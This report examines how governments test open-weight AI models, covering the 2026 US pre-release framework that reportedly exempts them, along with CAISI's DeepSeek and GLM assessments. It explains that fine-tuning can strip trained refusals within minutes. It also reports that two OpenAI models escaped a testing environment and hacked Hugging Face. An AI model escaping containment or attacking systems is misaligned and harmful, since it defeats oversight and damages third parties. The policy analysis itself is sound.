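# Government testing of open-weight AI models: what is measured and what is missed

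## Open-weight models and the public bodies that test them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai release models this way. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and the public can use it only through the developer's services. Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced models. These bodies mostly test for abilities that could help someone hack computer networks or make biological and chemical weapons, and for the strength of the protections against such use. Much of the early testing was of closed models from a few American companies. It is less clear how well the testing covers open-weight models. The US government has published detailed assessments of several Chinese open-weight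 models, but its scheme for testing models before release reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. A developer trains the model by adjusting the weights on an enormous quantity of text until the predictions improve. Further training on chosen examples then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which total hundreds of gigabytes for a large model. Anyone with those files, a short program describing how the layers fit together, and enough computing power can run the model.

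"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of two years of testing by the British government's AI Security Institute, defines open-source models as those whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available. Few of the well-known downloadable models meet that standard, because their developers don't release the training data, but officials and journalists often call them open-source anyway. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use or misuse a model, because the weights are enough. It matters more to testers, who need the training data to check whether a model has already seen the test questions.

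A person who has a model's weights can do more with it than a customer of a closed model can. They can copy the model, share it, and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot log requests or close accounts. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, for example to improve its Portuguese or to stop it from refusing requests. They can store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, though this usually reduces quality. Researchers can also observe and change the model's internal calculations while it runs. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they can inspect the training examples and refuse the job.

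The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open weights with supporting research, letting many people probe models for flaws, and making the market less concentrated. But people with harmful aims have the same freedom to use the models, and nobody oversees what they do.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. It can remove the files from its own page, but it cannot delete copies that others have downloaded or make their owners install a corrected version. The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads can still slow the spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make a harmful model obsolete sooner. When the developer of a closed model learns of a flaw, it can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once.

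A test result that arrives after release is less useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Evaluators can still use it to warn users and inform governments, but the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation. However, evaluators can examine a model they download without anyone's permission, and far more closely than one they reach through a company's servers.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

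Suppose a developer runs a chat service on one of its models and also publishes that model's weights. A user of the service asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A classifier, a separate program that sorts dangerous requests from harmless ones, may block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may refuse to answer, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers, a second classifier may block the answer before the user sees it, and staff who notice repeated requests of this kind may ban the account.

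The same user then downloads the weights and asks the copy the same question at home. The copy is still trained to refuse, but it runs without the classifiers, the monitoring or the threat of a ban because these were never part of the files.

Model-level safeguards, such as refusals, are trained into the weights. System-level safeguards include classifiers, monitoring and account bans, and a self-hosted copy has them only if its operator adds them. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models each decide which of these to add. Some developers publish content filters alongside their weights. The UK AI Security Institute considers these filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated abusers, and as components that other firms can build into products, but notes that anyone can trivially disable them. Model-level safeguards take slightly more work to remove. The institute reports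 that training a model on a few dozen examples can undo even current techniques for resisting tampering in a matter of minutes.

A measure of how well safeguards hold up can mean different things for a hosted model and an open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of malicious request. That comparison is useful for a hosted model, where an attacker has to find a prompt that works. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead, so for an open-weight model the time spent on prompting is only an upper limit on the effort an attack requires.

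### How evaluators test a model

Most testing starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The British institute's benchmarks in chemistry and biology each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Human specialists, most with doctorates, scored about 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions, which provides a baseline for the models' scores. A score on one set of questions is still an imperfect measure of ability. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from the accuracy expected across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

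The British institute wrote its chemistry and biology questions privately. A held-out benchmark is one whose makers keep the questions private so that no model can have trained on them. Developers train models on much of the public web, so questions and answers posted there can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory as much as skill. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for errors or bias. Open weights make it a little easier to keep questions private, because an evaluator can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending the questions to the company under test.

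A model's score also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. A model that fails with a one-line instruction may succeed with worked examples, several attempts and more time to reason, so a low score can result from a weak model or from too little elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute ran each task ten times per model unless it stated otherwise, and it acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

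An agent scaffold is software that lets a language model, which by itself only produces text, use tools. The scaffold reads the model's text, picks out a command such as "open this file" or "search for this phrase", carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software engineering problems, the British institute compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by the institute's most recent tests, which covered models released up to October 2025, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy. Either way, a test with a basic scaffold can understate what people will get out of the same model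 a few months later. The same is true of closed models, but their developers can watch for new uses and respond.

Elicitation for open-weight models includes retraining, because a determined user can retrain them. The UK AI Security Institute argues that testing only a model's inputs and outputs leaves the risks from modification unmeasured. It recommends audits with full access to the weights, in which evaluators fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and then measure the worst it can do. It ranks these audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, but describes its rankings as the best guesses of its technical staff.

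### The public bodies

The US centre sits within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a change announced on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Under its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of US "adversaries", including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The mandate has no separate provision for open weights, but the centre evaluates open-weight models as part of its work on adversary systems, because Chinese companies publish so many of their models.

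The title of that page reflects a second change of name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the following day. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October. NIST gives no exact date for the renaming, but it most likely happened in the two weeks after the order.

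The new name does not widen what the centre tests. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already covers under "artificial intelligence". NIST still lists older work under the old name, such as the "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2". A change in who runs the centre may matter more. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House after what one official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

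Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Within about two years of its founding, it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Besides weapons and hacking, it studies whether models could escape human control and how they affect the people who use them.

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It has legal powers over developers, whereas the American centre relies on voluntary agreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute, also set up in 2024, belongs to the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. It writes guidance on evaluation and on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

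These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the US institute founded in November 2024. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network works on shared measurement methods and does not approve models. China, where DeepSeek and Z.ai are based, is not a member.

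### Six questions about coverage

The US centre pointed out on NIST's website that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Six questions make it easier to judge coverage, meaning how much of what matters about a model has been tested. The same questions apply to closed models, so the two can be compared, but open weights change what counts as a good answer.

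1. Which models does the body test? The British institute concentrates on the most capable systems and tests open-source models "where relevant". An open-weight model some months behind the leaders may fall outside that focus, although by then it may have the very abilities that worried evaluators in the leaders. The UK AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, put the distance between open and closed models at four to eight months.

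2. When does it test, relative to release? Pre-release testing is testing by an outside body before the public gets the model. For an open-weight model the date that counts is the publication of the weights, which need not be the day the model launches. Until then the developer can still retrain the model or keep the weights back.

3. For which risks? A body may measure skill at hacking and leave biology alone, or test whether a model refuses harmful requests without finding out how much it could help if it complied. General ability belongs here too, since it gives some idea of what people will be able to do with a model in areas nobody has tested.

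4. In which configuration? An evaluator can test a model through its developer's service, with the system-level safeguards in place, or as a downloaded copy without them. It can test the weights as published or after someone has altered them. The scaffold matters, and so does the serving configuration: the hardware, numerical precision and settings with which the evaluator runs a downloaded model. Two evaluators can run the same files and get different scores.

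5. How much does the body publish? The British institute keeps back the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and its trends report deliberately avoids comparing particular models or developers. The first choice is easy to defend, since a public list of the most dangerous questions would help the wrong people. The second leaves a company that is deciding whether to install a particular open-weight model with little to go on. It has to look to assessments of named models, such as those the US centre publishes.

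6. Who helps set the tests? A body may write its tests alone, hire specialists, borrow public benchmarks or invite comment from outside. The US centre did the last of these with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought public comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. The British institute has worked on open-weight safeguards with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community of volunteers. People who run and modify open-weight models every day are likely to know about failures that an evaluator would otherwise miss, such as a faulty setting that depresses a model's scores. Developers also have an interest in how their models score, so it matters whether outsiders only comment on a test or help to choose its questions.

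## The US pre-release testing scheme and its exemption for open-weight models

The US government first gained access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, when the centre at NIST was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site. Before its first change of name, the centre also took part in a joint pre-deployment exercise with the British institute, according to NIST. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which it would test models in classified environments for national security risks before their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described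 this as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails to beat China.

All five companies are best known for closed models. Meta and Nvidia, the two American developers of open models that TechCentral.ie names, were not among the five. OpenAI had released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025, so its agreement could in principle have covered such a release.

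CAISI was meanwhile losing influence in Washington. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took the section about the three new agreements off its website without explanation.

Officials were also drafting an executive order on pre-release testing. Trump postponed one version in May, hours before its signing was due to be announced. CyberScoop reported that this draft gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

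### How the June order works

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. They had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework through which developers would bring their strongest models to the government.

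A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a threshold on the classified benchmarks. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public gets the model after that.

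The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. Press accounts usually describe the period as the last month before public release. Open-weight developers don't usually release in stages like this, but a developer can host the model on its own servers for selected partners and publish the weights later.

The threshold depends on hacking ability alone. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the scheme, although biosecurity is part of CAISI's mandate. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the director of NIST only a consulting role. BGR points out that the May draft left the Commerce Department out of the consultation.

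The order does not mention open weights either, so it would cover an open-weight model that passed the threshold like any other model. The order does not require a licence to develop, publish or distribute models, so the developer of such a model could still have declined to take part. The framework added the exemption two months later.

### What the framework reportedly covers

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, administration officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies, reportedly including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended that meeting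 or heard about it.

The Wall Street Journal reported the exemption that evening in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). According to the article, the framework calls for government review of closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks, but would exempt open-weight models, including Nvidia's. Politico published the same account on 5 August, citing three people, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

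Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two criteria. The 30-day review's security rules limit employees' access to the model and require storage in a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to public release. The framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after they are released.

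The scheme therefore gives open-weight models two separate protections. The first exempts developers from pre-release testing, and the second assures users that the framework won't be used against models they have already downloaded. The government could drop the first and keep the second by testing open-weight models before release but not applying the framework to them afterwards.

The scheme does not cover Chinese open-weight models either. Fung, in *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing*, cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials told the American companies this. A voluntary American scheme had little power over Chinese developers anyway, but the US government can test their models without their help once the weights are public.

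Ramkumar's sources expected the scheme to cover the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit any. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

Several news organisations reported the exemption separately and agree on the main point, but their reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. The details are less certain than the exemption itself, especially the wording of definitions that the sources called unclear.

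### Attempts to obtain the text

Officials described the exemption as provisional from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, drew on American coverage to report in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

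The White House did not publish the framework, and critics on the left and the right objected. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September more than two dozen organisations from both sides wrote to the White House asking for the text (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

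Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had already sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wants the scheme's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index that came with the reply lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government is withholding partly on national security grounds.

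The index also contains the best evidence that the scheme is in use. It lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The oldest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework document, so the government was apparently approving partners while it was still writing the rules. Bot Mutiny notes that the reply does not show what the framework requires or which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the open-weight exemption from any official document.

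The refusal of 30 October is the latest known development on publication, and there are no reports that the exemption has changed. The voluntary self-regulation framework that technology executives signed in late September is a separate document (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

### What CAISI has published on open-weight models

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order.

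Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause in a letter to two White House officials. The *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) cites the Journal's article and praises CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. In a press release of 30 June, Budd's office (2026) called for CAISI to resume publishing. Budd evidently thought the pause threatened the work on Chinese models.

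CAISI later published assessments of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report, and GLM-5.3, which came out in August. NIST lists joint work with the British institute between the two. The pause may have ended once the framework was ready, or it may never have applied to Chinese models. Transformer later stated that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but this is accurate for June at most.

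The table shows the assessments on NIST's list that cover open-weight models. The list has no publication dates, so the last column is inferred from the release and testing dates.

| Model assessed | Developer's country | Release | CAISI's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several earlier DeepSeek models | China | 2025 or earlier | 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | By April 2026 | April 2026 or later; CAISI tested it in April |
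| GLM-5.2 | China | 16 June 2026 | After 16 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 14 August 2026; weights about 28 August | After the release of the weights |

Every model in the table is Chinese. NIST lists no report devoted to an American open-weight model, although the list may be incomplete and CAISI may have done classified work. OpenAI's gpt-oss may have served as one of the American comparison models in the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. That would have produced some scores, but they would be a poor substitute for a report, because evaluators choose tests to answer questions about the main subject, such as whether a Chinese model echoes its government's positions, and have no reason to look for weaknesses specific to the comparison model.

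A company choosing between a Chinese and an American open-weight model can read a US government assessment of the Chinese model, but probably won't find a comparable one for the American model. This is partly because CAISI has a mandate to assess adversaries' systems. But CAISI could test an open-weight model from Nvidia the same way it tested GLM-5.2, regardless of the August framework's exemptions, because evaluators can download the model without an agreement.

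### Reasons for the exemption

The White House has not explained the exemption, according to Tech Brew, so most of the reasons in circulation are outsiders' guesses or their own arguments for it.

A common guess is that open-weight models were exempted because of competition with China. TechCentral.ie judged that the government probably wanted to help the United States keep up. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are cheap to use, and customers can switch between downloadable models fairly easily. If American releases are slow or unpredictable, businesses and governments abroad may settle on Chinese models instead. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports this argument about restrictions on American models in general. Nvidia also had a chance to make its case, since its chief executive,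 Jensen Huang, met Trump, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before the August meeting, according to Mitchell. No source says that this led to the exemption.

The argument is plausible, but it isn't a strong reason to treat open models differently from closed ones, because OpenAI and Google also compete with Chinese developers and their models are in the scheme. The main drawback for an open-weight developer would be a delay of a month or somewhat more, which a small laboratory might find hard to bear but Nvidia would not. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

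Another possible reason for the exemption is that open-weight models are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that they did not yet match the top American models, and the UK AI Security Institute has put the gap at four to eight months. By the time an open-weight model can do something dangerous, the government will probably have seen a closed model do it first, and defenders will have had a few months to prepare. That is a good reason to prioritize closed models when testers are short of time.

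The lag is a poor reason for a blanket exemption, though. The scheme already has a threshold, and a model well behind the leaders would fall below it without an exemption. The exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model is good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, and by then the lag has closed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the August meeting, and in Z.ai's own tests the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one public hacking benchmark. GLM-5.3 is Chinese and would have been outside the scheme anyway, but an American open-weight model could reach the same level.

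A related problem is the meaning of "state-of-the-art". If it means close to the best model available, the threshold rises whenever a laboratory releases a stronger model. A model that would have worried officials in January could then no longer count as state-of-the-art by September, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. The order seems to allow a fixed threshold, which would avoid this problem, but it is not known whether the framework uses one.

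If an open-weight model is tested only after release, attackers get it on the same day as the testers, and a careful assessment takes weeks. Some people still see little point in testing before release, because universities, companies and governments can all examine the published files afterwards. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai came about this way.

Tech Brew gives a different reason for the exemption: a government safety review of open-weight models would have little effect, since users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. That is a serious objection to testing refusals, but the American scheme measures hacking ability, which stays in the weights after someone has removed the refusals. If anything, the result should be more reliable for an open-weight model, because no classifier or account ban will limit the public's access to that ability. The more serious weakness is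 that the scheme is voluntary, so the government could only ask a developer to delay a release.

### What defenders gain from open weights

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, gave supporters of open models their best example. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mitchell describes an analysis in which Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models on the internet between 9 and 13 July. When the company investigated, the guardrails on leading American models kept them from helping. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

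An investigator has to read malicious code, work out what it does and sometimes reproduce an attack. A request for help with this work can look like a request from a criminal, and a closed model's provider has to decide which it is. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can adjust or remove the model's refusals, and it doesn't have to send evidence of the attack to another company.

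The episode is good evidence that defenders need access to capable open-weight models, but weaker evidence for skipping a test before release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If it had held the weights back for another 30 days, Hugging Face could have downloaded them on 16 July, three days after the last recorded hacking action. The delay might have slowed the start of the investigation, and it could matter more in another case, but the government could name a company like Hugging Face as a trusted partner and give it the model early. Closed-model providers could also fix the original problem by giving verified investigators versions that refuse less.

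### The case for testing before publication

The main argument against the exemption is that it covers models that developers cannot withdraw once the weights are published. The government can still press the developer of a closed model to restrict it after launch. Tech Brew mentions an abrupt export control order in June on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Such an order cannot retrieve copies of open weights from thousands of private computers.

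Testing a model shortly before release limits what the developer can do about a worrying result. Officials want to see models that are nearly ready for launch, when it is too late to select the training data more carefully, a step the UK AI Security Institute recommends. Within 30 days, a developer could do some further training, publish a weaker version, or postpone the release. Further training would offer little protection because users can reverse it. The useful responses are therefore mostly to delay publication or decide not to publish, and a commercial developer may resist both.

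The trusted-partner stage seems more valuable. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and whichever side starts first has an advantage. Several weeks of early access would let the operators of hospitals, banks and power networks look for weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else could use the model. Early access would help more with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because once the weights are public nobody can monitor attackers or close their accounts. Z.ai similarly gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before it published the weights.

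The exemption also makes it harder for organisations to assess their risks, according to Campus Technology, because they often run a mixture of closed and open-weight models. It adds that customers won't learn which tests the government ran on a closed model or what counted as a pass. For now, buyers know little more about a closed model than that the government has looked at it, and they lack even that information about American open-weight models.

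The exemption may hurt the developers it appears to help. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will come to prefer closed models with an implied government seal of approval. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were also largely absent when the White House previewed the framework. Nvidia attended, but one of the world's largest companies can hardly represent volunteer projects. Exempt developers that want a government test have no known way to get one under the framework.

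On balance, the arguments support a narrower exemption than the reported one. Most open-weight models are too weak at hacking to justify a month of secure government testing, and the threshold would exclude them anyway. For the few above the threshold, the benefit of warning defenders first probably outweighs the harm of a short delay. The main uncertainty is whether their developers would volunteer.

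### Bills in Congress

In a comment quoted by TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, points to a deeper problem than the exemption: the United States has no predictable process, set down in law, for evaluating the security of leading models. The administration can extend the framework to open weights, or abandon it, without telling the public.

Three proposals in Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would replace this arrangement with legislation. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. It is unclear whether any of them would set different rules for open-weight and closed models, but even the same rules would affect the two kinds differently.

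Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If the act covers open-weight models, it would come closest to closing the gap that the August framework leaves, because the government can keep weights out of circulation only by acting before they are published. It would also impose the heaviest burden on open developers, who could no longer decline a review. A power to block a model after release would do much less, because the government could stop companies from hosting the model but could not remove private copies.

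The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These evaluators could examine an open-weight model long before its release, perhaps early enough to influence the training data. Liability is harder to apply. If a stranger retrained a downloaded model to work as an autonomous agent, and the agent broke into a hospital's network by mistake, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the original weights, the retraining or the deployment. If the original developer remained liable for every altered copy, publishing weights might become too risky for any American company.

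The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies more on outside auditors. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement of support on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that a competitive market of independent verifiers would work, whereas trying to write perfect rules would not. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

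An earlier version of the bill, from July, shows how rules written with closed models in mind can fit open ones badly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists several events that the July text counted as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody was harmed. One was unauthorised access to a model's weights. For a closed model, that means theft, and it is a useful warning that the model may be out of its developer's control. But anyone may download an open-weight model once it is published, so this trigger could apply only before publication. The July text also counted loss of control of a model as an incident, but a developer that has published its weights may never learn that someone has lost control of a copy.

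## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how the US government measures general capability

CAISI can test a publicly downloadable model without a new law or the developer's consent. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Seven months later it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It combined scores on separate benchmarks into one measure of general ability, then converted that measure into the number of months the model was behind the leaders.

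### The September 2025 comparison

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models cost more for similar performance, were easier to hijack and jailbreak, and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

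These headline findings mostly compare DeepSeek with closed models. gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, did less well. CAISI republished eight of the performance scores in December 2025, when it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of those eight benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (54.8% to 42.6%), and lost on the two hacking benchmarks. This comparison would have been more useful to a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines in 2025, but NIST left it out of the announcement.

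Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation was a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

The political framing angered people who build open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models, called the evaluation a "hit piece" and accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights at home, which sends nothing. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't affect the benchmark scores, because CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Hartford also complained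 that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. In fact, CAISI included gpt-oss, which is open, although adding Meta's Llama or a Mistral model would have helped to show whether weak safeguards were unique to DeepSeek.

A narrower criticism is better supported. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores on knowledge tests were close to DeepSeek's published scores, but its SWE-bench Verified scores were far lower. They blamed a weak harness, or agent scaffold. GPT-5 and Opus 4 scored only 63.0% and 66.7% in CAISI's tests, so the harness may have lowered their scores too. CAISI probably understated what V3.1 could do, but it is less clear that it overstated the gap between the models.

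### The nine benchmarks for V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 23 April 2026 under a permissive licence, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. CAISI (2026) published its evaluation on 1 May. It covered ability and cost, but not refusals, hijacking or censorship, all of which the 2025 comparison had included.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, except for PortBench, where it gives the percentage of hidden tests passed. The last row is CAISI's combined measure of ability.

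| Domain | Benchmark | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
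| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI built PortBench. In each task, the model receives a working command-line tool, a program operated by typing commands, and must rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI runs hidden test cases on the new version and records the percentage it passes, so a version that only partly works still earns credit. The tasks resemble real work, and CAISI keeps them private.

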